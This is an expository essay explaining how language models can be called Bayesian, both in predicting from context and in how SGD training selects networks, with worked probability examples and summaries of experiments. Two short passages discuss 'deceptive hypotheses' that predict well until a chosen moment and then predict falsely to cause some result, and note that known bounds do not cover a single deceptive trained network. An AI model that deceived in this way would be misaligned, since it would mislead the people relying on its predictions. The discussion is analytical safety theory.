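# Two senses in which language models are Bayesian: inference within a context and selection by training

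## What "Bayesian" means for a prompt and for a training run

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every word that might come next. Researchers call language models Bayesian in two senses. In the first, a trained network predicts the next word roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would if it had to infer what kind of text it was reading from the words so far. In the second, training produces each network that fits the training data with roughly the probability Bayes' rule assigns to it. The words "prior", "data" and "posterior" refer to different things in the two senses.

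### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and gets eight heads. Nobody knows the coin's bias, q, which is the share of heads it would give in the long run. Every value of q between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the first flip. In this example it is uniform, which means that all values of q start out equally likely.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. For one particular sequence of eight heads and two tails, the likelihood is q⁸(1 − q)², which is about 0.0067 for a coin with a bias of 0.8 and about 0.00098 for a fair coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. Since the prior was flat, a bias of 0.8 has nearly seven times the posterior density of a bias of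 0.5.

The Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is an average over every possible bias, each weighted by its posterior probability. Under a uniform prior, the average is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Here it gives 9/12, or 0.75. This is lower than the single most probable bias, 0.8, because ten flips are too few to rule out coins that are less biased than these results suggest.

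A prediction of this kind, formed by averaging many hypotheses' predictions with weights equal to their current probabilities, is a *mixture*. The probability that the mixture gives to the next observation, after everything observed so far, is the *posterior predictive*:

P(next | past) = Σ P(hypothesis | past) × P(next | hypothesis, past)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses (for a continuous quantity like the coin's bias it becomes an integral). Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that a mixture is easy to mistake for a static average. In fact it adapts, because the weights move with the data. The coin mixture puts 0.5 on heads before any flip, 2/3 after a single head, and 0.75 after eight heads in ten.

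### Training and inference

Training uses data to set a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Inference then uses those weights to turn a prompt into a prediction.

The prediction is a list of probabilities over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In training, the correct token is the one that comes next in the training text. The model is scored by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The loss is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability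 of 1. The cumulative log loss is the sum of the losses along a sequence.

Log loss rewards accurate probabilities. If "all" follows a phrase 44% of the time, a model gets the lowest average loss on that phrase by giving "all" a probability of 0.44. Ortega and colleagues consider a process that picks a hidden source at random and then generates a sequence from it. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss on such data is the Bayesian mixture over the sources, even though the sources don't appear in the loss formula.

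To lower the loss, developers use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) or one of its close relatives. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, sets out the procedure in three steps: draw a small sample of the data, use it to approximate the gradient, and update the weights. The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

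new weights = old weights − step size × estimated gradient

Using a small sample means each step takes less computation but is noisier. Because of this noise and the random starting weights, two runs on the same data can end with different networks, so we can ask how likely training is to produce a particular network.

This first stage of training, on a very large body of text, is called pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin list two further stages, instruction tuning and preference alignment. Instruction tuning continues with the same loss on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment uses reinforcement learning, or another reward-based method, to make preferred answers more likely. Because this last stage no longer just minimises log loss on a body of text, arguments that start from log loss apply most directly to pretraining.

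At inference the weights stay fixed. A prompt may contain worked examples of a task the model has never seen in that form, and the model may do the task better because of them, but the examples change only the context and the network's internal activations. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of improvement, which involves no gradient step, *in-context learning*. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) notes that a conventional model processes the information in a prompt afresh on every request and keeps none of it afterward. That paper proposes an architecture that would write such information into the weights instead, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model edits its own weights. Systems like these would make the distinction between inference and training less clear. In an ordinary model the two stages are separate, and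 one sense of "Bayesian" applies to each.

### The in-context sense

The first claim is about a network whose weights no longer change. Call the text in its context x, and call the unobserved source, rule or author that generated the text the *latent task*. In the in-context sense, a network is Bayesian if

network's probability for the next token, given x ≈ Σ P(task | x) × P(next token | task, x)

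with the sum running over all the latent tasks that could have produced the text. In words: the network predicts as if it were averaging over those tasks, after updating their probabilities on the text so far. This is the coin's posterior predictive again, with tasks in place of biases and tokens in place of flips.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this account for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In one of their examples, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". "Physicist" would suit a biography, but the first two statements favour a task in which nationality follows a name, and GPT-3 put its largest probability on "Polish". In their analysis, each further example shifts more of the posterior towards the task that the examples share. They assume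 that the model has matched the distribution of its pretraining text exactly. Under that assumption the formula follows from the rules of probability, but how closely a real network matches it is still an open question.

For coin flips, the exact Bayesian answer can be calculated and compared with a model's output. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences of ones and zeros. For each sequence, they drew a new bias from a uniform prior and then drew the digits using that bias. They call any transformer trained on data from this two-step process a *Bayes-filtered transformer*. After training, they kept the weights fixed and gave the network a prompt of 32 digits, five of them ones. They let it generate many long continuations and recorded the share of ones in each completed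 sequence. The distribution of those shares closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior for the bias, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. With an empty prompt, the distribution was close to the uniform prior.

The prior in this sense comes from the training data. If most of the training coins had been nearly fair, seeing eight heads in ten flips would shift the ideal network's prediction far less. With a prior as concentrated as if 49 heads and 49 tails had already come up, the network would assign a probability of 58/110, about 0.53, to another head.

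The in-context sense is a claim about what the network outputs. It doesn't require the network to contain a list of tasks or to calculate with Bayes' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this kind of inference "amortized" because pretraining finds a good prediction rule once and the model reuses it on every later prompt.

### The training sense

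The second claim is about the training procedure. Let D be the training data and f a function, meaning a complete pattern of outputs for given inputs. (Many different settings of the weights can compute the same function.) In the training sense, a procedure is Bayesian if

P(training on D returns f) ≈ P(f | D)

If someone ran the training many times from different random starting points, the fraction of runs that produced a given function would be about equal to that function's posterior probability.

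The right-hand side needs a prior over functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the prior of a function f as the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights computes f. A function that occupies a large share of weight space therefore has a large prior. The likelihood is 1 if the function gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then zero for functions that get any example wrong, and for the rest it is the prior rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

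Suppose a network can compute only three functions, with A taking up 0.6 of weight space, B 0.3 and C 0.1. The training data include an example that A gets wrong, while B and C fit everything. Ruling out A leaves 0.4 of the prior, so the posterior of B is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the posterior of C is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the training sense holds for this network, a thousand training runs should return B about 750 times and C about 250 times. The claim would be false if SGD returned C much more often than that, perhaps because C is easier to reach from typical starting points. Mingard and colleagues tested the claim by this sort of counting on small classification problems, training between ten thousand and a million networks for each estimate.

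The all-or-nothing likelihood is too strict for a language model, since no network predicts text perfectly. The natural replacement is the probability the network assigns to the whole training text, which equals e raised to minus the cumulative log loss. If one network's total loss is 10 higher than another's, its likelihood is about 22,000 times smaller.

The claim can also be made about weights rather than functions. The noise in SGD keeps the weights moving even after the loss stops falling, and under suitable conditions their long-run distribution is a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists such conditions, among them batches much smaller than the data set and gradient noise that varies only slowly across weight space. This posterior is "tempered", meaning that it is sharper or flatter than the ordinary one depending on a temperature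 that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. Without noise, the temperature is zero and SGD becomes plain gradient descent.

In either version, a training run ends with one network. Suppose B answers "yes" to some new question and C answers "no". A Bayesian who averaged over both would put 0.75 on "yes". A single trained network computes either B or C, so it gives one answer outright, and 0.75 is only the frequency of "yes" across runs. Averaging over networks is a separate technique, Bayesian deep learning, which *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) contrasts with the single solution that SGD-like methods return.

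### The two claims side by side

| | In-context sense | Training sense |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Which latent task produced the text in the context | Which function, of those the network could compute, to adopt |
| Where the prior comes from | How common each task is in the training text | How much of weight space each function occupies |
| What counts as data | The tokens in the context | The training set |
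| When updating happens | At inference, token by token, with fixed weights | During training, as the weights change |
| What comes out | An average over tasks | A single network |

The training text plays a different role in each sense. It supplies the prior for inference within a context, but in training it is the evidence, and the prior there is in place before the first training step. "The model's prior" can therefore refer to either prior, and the literature does not always distinguish them. For example, in its discussion of whether deep neural networks are Bayesian predictors, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) covers both the account of in-context learning by Xie and colleagues and a comparison of SGD-trained networks with a Bayesian posterior.

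The difference matters for *deceptive hypotheses*, which predict well until a chosen moment and then predict falsely to bring about some result. The mathematical bound on the harm they can do applies to mixtures, which average the predictions of different hypotheses. A deceptive source that might have written the text in the context is one term in such an average, but a deceptive network returned by training makes every prediction alone, so the bound does not cover it.

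## The view that a trained model averages over possible tasks as it reads its context

The argument that language models do Bayesian inference within a context starts from the result that a mixture over the sources of the training text has the lowest expected log loss. Researchers have since found that small transformers trained on artificial data match this mixture very closely, while ordinary language models match it less consistently.

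### Why the mixture has the lowest log loss

A training set could be made from flips of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. For each sequence, someone picks a coin at random, flips it many times and writes down the results, but not which coin it was. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 come from each coin. About 400 of the sequences from the 80% coin start with heads, as do about 100 of those from the 20% coin. Of the roughly 500 sequences that start with heads, about 320 + 20 = 340, or 68%, have heads on the second flip too.

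Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the 0.8 coin has a posterior probability of 0.8, and the mixture's prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The numbers agree because drawing the coin first and the flips second builds the Bayesian average into the frequencies, so a predictor only has to match the frequencies to reproduce it. Ortega and colleagues call data of this kind "Bayes-filtered", hence the name "Bayes-filtered transformer".

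The general argument works the same way. Let c be a context and let P(x | c) be the probability that token x comes next among training sequences that begin with c. By the rules of probability, P(x | c) is the posterior predictive over the tasks.

Now take any model, and write Q(x | c) for the probability it gives to x. Its expected log loss after c splits into two parts:

expected loss = −Σ P(x | c) log P(x | c) + Σ P(x | c) log [P(x | c) / Q(x | c)]

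where both sums run over the possible next tokens. The first part is the entropy of the next token, which no model can change. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. So at every context that can occur in training, a model reaches the lowest expected loss only by giving the posterior predictive. After one head in the two-coin example, a prediction of 0.68 has an expected loss of 0.627. Betting on the more probable coin alone, with a prediction of 0.8, costs 0.667, and a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.693.

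The argument is about the minimiser of the training loss, and it applies even to a table of frequencies compiled by hand. SGD matters only as a way of getting near the minimum, and any other optimiser that got there would produce the same predictions on contexts that occur in training. By itself, the argument doesn't guarantee that a given network will get there. Aswadi and colleagues list what the ideal case requires: enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The argument also doesn't determine what a model predicts in contexts that never occur in training, because they contribute nothing to the loss.

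Ortega and colleagues derived this result for networks with a memory, then tested a small recurrent network, which reads one coin flip at a time and updates its memory. They trained it on sequences of ten flips from coins of unknown bias. Predicting the next flip requires only the number of heads and tails so far, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should leave the memory in the same state. A plot of the network's memory states closely resembled the grid of states of an ideal counter. They add that training runs from different random starting points can produce different internal mechanisms for the same task.

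The tasks can be more complex than coins. In another of their examples, each task is a computer program that prints a sequence, and each extra bit of program length halves the prior. The mixture over all such programs is known as Solomonoff's prior, a standard theoretical ideal of general-purpose prediction.

### From training text to prompts

A prompt full of worked examples doesn't look much like a training document. A biography might give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. In the prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie, "Mahatma Gandhi" comes right after "German", which is improbable under any of the tasks behind ordinary biographies. Xie and colleagues asked whether Bayesian inference could still identify the right task from such text.

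Xie and colleagues modelled each document with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each one. The latent task sets the probabilities of the moves. With n examples in the prompt, the likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one is e^(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong task's share of the posterior shrinks exponentially. The unnatural joins between examples add an error to r. They proved that the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as n grows, provided that each example carries more information about the task than the joins can obscure. Suppose a typical example is ten times as likely under the right task as under a wrong one, and a join can distort this ratio by at most a factor of three. Each example then still favours the right task by more than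 three to one, and five examples favour it by about 400 to one.

They also trained transformers and recurrent networks on a small artificial dataset built this way. Both learned in context, and the latent-task structure of the data was crucial to that ability. Their theory does not explain why larger models did better in context even when their pretraining loss was no lower. The derivation determines a model's predictions only at the minimum loss, so two models with the same higher loss can make their errors in different places.

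### Why one pass over the data matters

Real training sets are finite, and a network that sees the same text many times can lower its loss by memorising it. The posterior predictive then no longer has the lowest training loss. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, reply that developers of large models now typically go through the data only once. Each batch is then a fresh sample from whatever process generates the text, so each update is a noisy step down the *expected* loss, which is the quantity in the derivation. They conclude that posterior approximation describes this kind of training better than the traditional account, in which training finds the weights that best fit a fixed dataset. Aitchison (2024) similarly argues in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that training once on each example optimises the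 loss on new data. The argument weakens as developers repeat more of their data.

Müller and colleagues used this reading to explain some odd generalisations. They gave small transformers sets of noisy points from simple curves and had them predict further points. A network trained only on step functions predicted smooth curves, because an average over many steps in slightly different positions is smooth. They trained another network on level sine waves and sloping straight lines. When they gave it points from a gently sloping sine wave, which belongs to neither group, its predictions followed both the slope and the wave. The exact posterior predictive does the same, since it can mix waves with lines.

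### Reading a posterior from continuations

Comparing predictions one token at a time can miss differences in what forecasters believe. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks its bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next flip. If each then simulates long series of flips, treating every simulated result as if it were real, the first forecaster's series will all be about half heads. Each of the second's will be about 20% or 80% heads, because the first few simulated flips determine which bias the forecaster infers.

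The coin experiment by Aswadi and colleagues uses a method called *predictive Monte Carlo*, which relies on this difference. The method estimates tasks from a network's continuations of a prompt. The distribution of these tasks is the network's implicit posterior, or its implicit prior if the prompt is empty.

Besides the simple coin, they applied the method to three families of tasks: draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball, linear regression with eight coefficients, and Markov chains over ten symbols, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In networks trained on just four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the training tasks. After prompts of 8 or 16 observations from those tasks, the recovered posteriors matched the exact ones, though less clearly for the Markov chains. As they increased the number of training tasks, the posteriors moved away from those particular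 tasks and towards the wider family they came from. In the urn experiment, this shift was visible in the posteriors but not in the comparison of predictions.

On regression prompts from tasks outside the training set, the posterior that Aswadi and colleagues recovered matched neither of the two Bayesian answers they had calculated. They can't tell whether the network departs from both or the method fails on these prompts. The method depends on Bruno de Finetti's theorem about *exchangeable* sequences, in which every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. Such a sequence behaves as if a fixed hidden source had produced it, and that source can be identified from the long-run frequencies. A trained network's continuations may be only approximately exchangeable. Attempts to check this on TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, have been inconclusive, and nobody knows whether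 the method carries over to large language models.

### Predicting a transformer's errors

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compared transformers with exact Bayesian predictors, measuring performance in bits. They trained transformers with up to 26 million parameters on artificial sequences from known families. For each family, they computed the predictions of a Bayesian who knows the family and the prior but not the parameters that generated the sequence.

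Their simplest test measured how much a prior improves prediction. A network trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 should predict such coins better than a network trained on every bias from 0 to 1. Over 256 flips, the advantage was 2.290 bits for exact Bayesian prediction and 2.293 bits for the transformer.

In a harder family, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. The code that links symbols to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the context. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor loses 0.038 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knows the code and the chains. Two eight-layer transformers lost 0.040. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs (0.124). The larger networks also trained on four times as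 many sequences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of extra training. It does show that a trained network's loss can remain well above the minimum.

Feder and Urbanke then changed the source of the text without retraining the networks, and worked out in advance how a Bayesian with the old assumptions would respond. In one test, the networks had trained on 64 symbols with a fixed code, and the researchers scrambled the code. A predictor built around the old code can't represent the new source, so it keeps incurring a penalty however much text it reads. For one setting, they calculated a long-run penalty of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the penalty was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. I give this result more weight than I would give a match on familiar data.

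 The transformer reproduced the Bayesian predictor's mistake, whereas a more flexible learner would eventually have worked out the new code.

In another test, they replaced one or both of the hidden chains partway through a sequence. Replacing both should increase the prediction loss by exactly twice as much as replacing one. The predicted increase was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. This is weaker evidence because, as they point out, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show the same doubling. They also measured when it helps to copy whatever followed a symbol the last time it appeared. In sequences where each symbol depends strongly on the previous one, using the order of the symbols improved the Bayesian predictor by 0.262 bits after 64 symbols, and the transformer by 0.263. In sequences of independent symbols, looking for such patterns made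 both slightly worse.

All of these tests change the text, not the network. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that agreement in loss doesn't establish that the network computes a posterior.

### Moving a belief inside the network

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) intervened on the network itself. Their data consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol shows the value of a "parent", which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two show the values of its "children", each of which copies the parent with probability p. The symbols come from three separate alphabets, for which p is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively.

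For the alphabet with p = 0.8, once one child is known, the parent has the same value with probability 0.8 and the other child does with probability 0.68, by the same arithmetic as for the two coins. If both children agree, the probability that the parent shares their value rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

The researchers trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 parameters each. They left out all training on the parent's value after both children had appeared in one alphabet per network. The networks did far better than a random baseline on these cases, apparently by reusing what they had learned from the other two alphabets. But they were less accurate than on familiar cases, and they gave two agreeing children less weight than Bayes' rule does.

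The researchers found a direction in the networks' activations that tracked which value of the parent the evidence favoured. They pushed the activations along this direction and measured the predictions for the parent and for the child that hadn't yet appeared. The two predictions changed together as Bayes' rule requires. For instance, with p = 0.8, a push that raises the parent's probability from 0.80 to 0.94 should raise the child's from 0.68 to about 0.76. This is better evidence of an internal belief than a match in outputs, because the two predictions wouldn't be expected to stay consistent if the network stored them separately. Mohammadpour and Franke don't claim that the result transfers directly to large models.

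### Coin flips in ordinary language models

Nobody can write down the prior behind a web-scale training set, so researchers can't calculate the exact Bayesian answer for an ordinary language model. They have mostly tested these models on simple data placed in a prompt.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for the *martingale property*, which any Bayesian must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. It means that data drawn from a Bayesian's own predictions can't shift those predictions on average. For example, under a uniform prior, eight heads in ten flips give a probability of 0.75 for another head. If the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to 10/13, and if it is tails, it falls to 9/13. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 0.75. A model violates the property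 if its predictions shift on average as it reads its own continuations.

Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin flips to models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but departures were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

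The failures on long continuations are the least surprising. Falck and colleagues note that small errors accumulate: a model with a 1% chance of straying at each step has a 22% chance of having strayed after 25 steps and a 63% chance after 100. A larger problem is that the test assumes exchangeable data. The flips were exchangeable, but training on ordinary text gives a model little basis for treating them that way. A list of heads and tails might come from a person making up random-looking results, or from a document whose subject is about to change. Predictions from a mixture that includes such sources can drift without violating Bayes' rule. Feder and Urbanke make a related point: if the training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family, there is no well-defined Bayesian predictor for the network to imitate. The violations are therefore evidence against Bayesian averaging that ignores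 order, and much weaker evidence against Bayesian averaging in general. The drawback of this defence is that, with enough freedom in the choice of sources, almost any pattern of predictions is Bayesian under some prior.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, set exchangeability aside and examined the updates directly. They asked open models from 2023 and 2024 for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. This bias is compatible with the in-context sense, in which the prior comes from the training text and needn't match real coins. But when a prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, the statement had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. This result is harder to reconcile with the in-context sense, because a Bayesian reader would treat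 the statement as strong evidence.

Actual flips had more effect than descriptions. As few as three improved the predictions substantially, although even 100 didn't make them fully accurate. Gupta and colleagues then used sequences in which the coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. Ordinary Bayesian counting didn't fit the models' predictions well, but a version in which the old counts of heads and tails are multiplied by a constant factor before each new flip is added did. A factor of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

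The discount is severe for some models, although Gupta and colleagues call it slight. With a factor of g, the total weight of past evidence can't exceed 1/(1 − g) flips, which is about 11 flips for a factor of 0.91 and 1.4 for 0.31. Discounting is sensible for someone who expects the coin to change, as it did here. The transformers that Feder and Urbanke trained on unchanging sources adapted to a change as slowly as a Bayesian who doesn't expect one. Training on varied text could reasonably lead a model to discount more, but a limit of 1.4 flips is hard to justify that way. Instruction tuning may partly explain the severe discounts, since it lowered the factor from 0.88 to 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it raised the factor in Mistral 7B.

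### Prompts unlike the training data

An informal note, *A Research Question*, describes a case in which Bayesian inference itself does badly. A network trains on sequences from two sources, one that produces a certain symbol two thirds of the time and one that produces it one third of the time. In the test sequence, the symbol appears half the time. Suppose it appears 55 times in the first 100 positions. By Bayes' rule, the first source is now 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the second, so the prediction for the next position is almost exactly 2/3. The right answer is 1/2, which an equal mixture of the two sources would have given. Müller and colleagues calculated a similar case and found that the predictions got worse with more data.

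The training loss does not determine what a network does with such a prompt, because long sequences of this kind are very rare in training. In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) ran small experiments on prompts from outside the training distribution. Their transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single source. They could also combine rules in ways that no source in the training data did, on prompts to which every source gave zero probability. Bayes' rule is undefined for those prompts because it would require dividing by zero. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this behaviour.

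These findings are compatible with the scrambled-code experiment, in which the transformer made the same error as the Bayesian predictor. Both results are possible because the training loss barely constrains a network on text that almost never appears in training. Müller and colleagues observed both behaviors in a single network. It followed the posterior closely on probable data, but switched to copying the nearest example as they made the data less probable.

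They also trained 100 small networks, from different random starts, on a task with only two inputs, where the answer to 0 was 0 and the answer to 1 was 1. The networks did well on both inputs, but their answers for the numbers in between varied widely. Tests of the in-context sense have the same limit, because they compared networks with fixed weights to a Bayesian calculation only on a chosen set of contexts. Agreement is evidence about those weights on those contexts, and a network that departed from the calculation only on other contexts would also have passed.

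## The view that training picks networks roughly as a Bayesian posterior would

Training data leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined, as the 100 small networks with two training inputs showed. In the training sense of "Bayesian", an outcome's frequency across runs depends on its volume, which is its share of weight space. The most direct evidence for this comes from small image classifiers.

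### From weights to functions

Mingard and colleagues call the correspondence between weights and functions the parameter-function map. Randomly drawn weights produce some functions far more often than others.

A single artificial neuron can show the effect. Its two weights, a and b, are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and it outputs "yes" for an input (x, y) when ax + by is positive and "no" otherwise. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the outputs depend on the signs of a, b and a + b. When a and b have the same sign, their sum has that sign too, so the patterns "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes" never occur. "Yes, yes, yes" and "no, no, no" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other four patterns each have a probability of 1/8.

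If we add one training example, in which the right output for (1, 0) is "yes", three patterns fit it. After rescaling, their probabilities are 1/2 for "yes, yes, yes", 1/4 for "yes, no, yes" and 1/4 for "yes, no, no". A random neuron that fits the example therefore outputs "yes" for (1, 1) with probability 3/4. The training data don't include (1, 1), so the higher probability of "yes" comes entirely from the volumes.

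Mingard and colleagues found that, in large networks, the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the same training data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and that simple functions have the highest ones. If this is right, it explains why networks with far more weights than training examples usually predict new data well. Such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so they could also fit real labels with countless functions that predict new data badly. On this view, functions that predict well fill most of the volume that fits the data, so almost any search method would find one.

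### Counting trained networks

For their main experiment in 2020, Mingard and colleagues trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 images. They defined a network's function as its set of answers on 100 other images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

To measure how often SGD reaches each function, they trained a network from random starting weights until it classified every training image correctly, then recorded its 100 answers. They did this a million times.

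The researchers needed a shortcut to sample from the Bayesian posterior, because random weights would essentially never fit 10,000 labels by luck. When a network is very wide and its weights are random, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, called a *Gaussian process*. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for any two images are correlated. Given those correlations and the training labels, standard formulas yield the posterior distribution of the outputs on the 100 test images. The researchers drew a million samples from this distribution and labeled each output "odd" or "even" by its sign.

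The two lists shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Only about 1 in 10²⁵ of the possible functions makes three errors or fewer.

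They found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a small dataset of ionosphere measurements, and for several variants of SGD. Changing the architecture also shifted a function's probability under training and under the posterior in the same direction. For example, adding a pooling layer, which is known to help with images, made the function with the fewest errors more probable under both.

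Their explanation is informal. If one function has ten billion times the volume of another, the route SGD takes could distort the odds by a factor of a hundred and the first function would still be a hundred million times as likely. The argument depends on large differences in volume, because the same distortion could determine which of two functions with similar volumes is more likely.

When the researchers replaced 20% of the digit labels with random ones, the volumes became more even and the agreement largely broke down. Functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The trained networks' average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. Text is also unpredictable, but a language model that sees each passage once isn't forced to memorise the noise the way these networks were.

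Even with clean labels, Mingard and colleagues found what they call "second order" differences. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for the larger batches lowered their error to 2.14%. The posterior over functions doesn't depend on batch size or step size, so these shifts must come from the optimiser.

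The experiment has two further limits that matter for deceptive hypotheses. A million runs are too few to measure the probability of a function that training reaches once in a billion runs. The experiment also treats two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on the 100 test images, even if they behave differently on other inputs.

### Noisy gradient steps as a random sampler

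A different argument for the training sense is about weights and begins with an algorithm from physics. A particle in a liquid drifts downhill while molecules knock it about at random. *Langevin sampling* moves a network's weights in the same way:

new weights = old weights − s × gradient of U + √(2s) × random noise

Here s is a small step size, and the noise is a fresh draw from a bell curve for every weight. Under mild conditions, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to e^(−U) in the long run. If U is the cumulative log loss minus the logarithm of the prior, then e^(−U) is proportional to the posterior, so the procedure is a Bayesian sampler.

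Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the noise from SGD's small batches makes it sample approximately from a Bayesian posterior. They kept the step size constant and assumed that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same throughout the region the weights move through, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic around its minimum. Under these assumptions, the long-run distribution of the weights is a Gaussian centred on the minimum.

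With a single weight, the comparison with the posterior takes two lines. Let a be the curvature of the average loss, c the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, and N the number of examples. Under a flat prior,

variance under SGD = step size × c / (2 × batch size × a)

variance under the posterior = 1 / (N × a)

The two are equal if the step size is 2 × batch size / (N × c). Mandt and colleagues proposed tuning SGD this way as a method of approximate Bayesian inference that takes little compute. Their result doesn't imply that a developer who picks the step size for speed or accuracy will choose this value.

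With many weights, a single step size may not be enough to make SGD's long-run distribution match the posterior. If the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction in weight space and 1 in another, the posterior's variance is 100 times as large in the flatter direction. SGD's distribution has the same shape if the gradient noise has equal variance in both directions. But if the noise variance is 100 times as large in the steep direction, the effects of noise and curvature cancel, and SGD's distribution has equal variance in both. This is a natural case under log loss, because the noise covariance equals the curvature when the model matches the data's true distribution.

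The assumptions also describe only the end of training. Mandt and colleagues say the assumptions often fail early on, when SGD is still searching for a minimum. A run that is stopped while the loss is still falling never reaches the long-run distribution.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared minima by their Bayesian *evidence*, which combines a minimum's depth with its breadth. At equal depth, multiplying the curvature in one direction by four halves the evidence, because a smaller share of the prior's weight settings fits the data. They proposed that gradients pull SGD towards deep minima while noise pushes it out of narrow ones, so an intermediate amount of noise should work best. They estimated the noise as step size × number of training examples / batch size. The best batch size should then rise in proportion to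 the step size and to the number of training examples.

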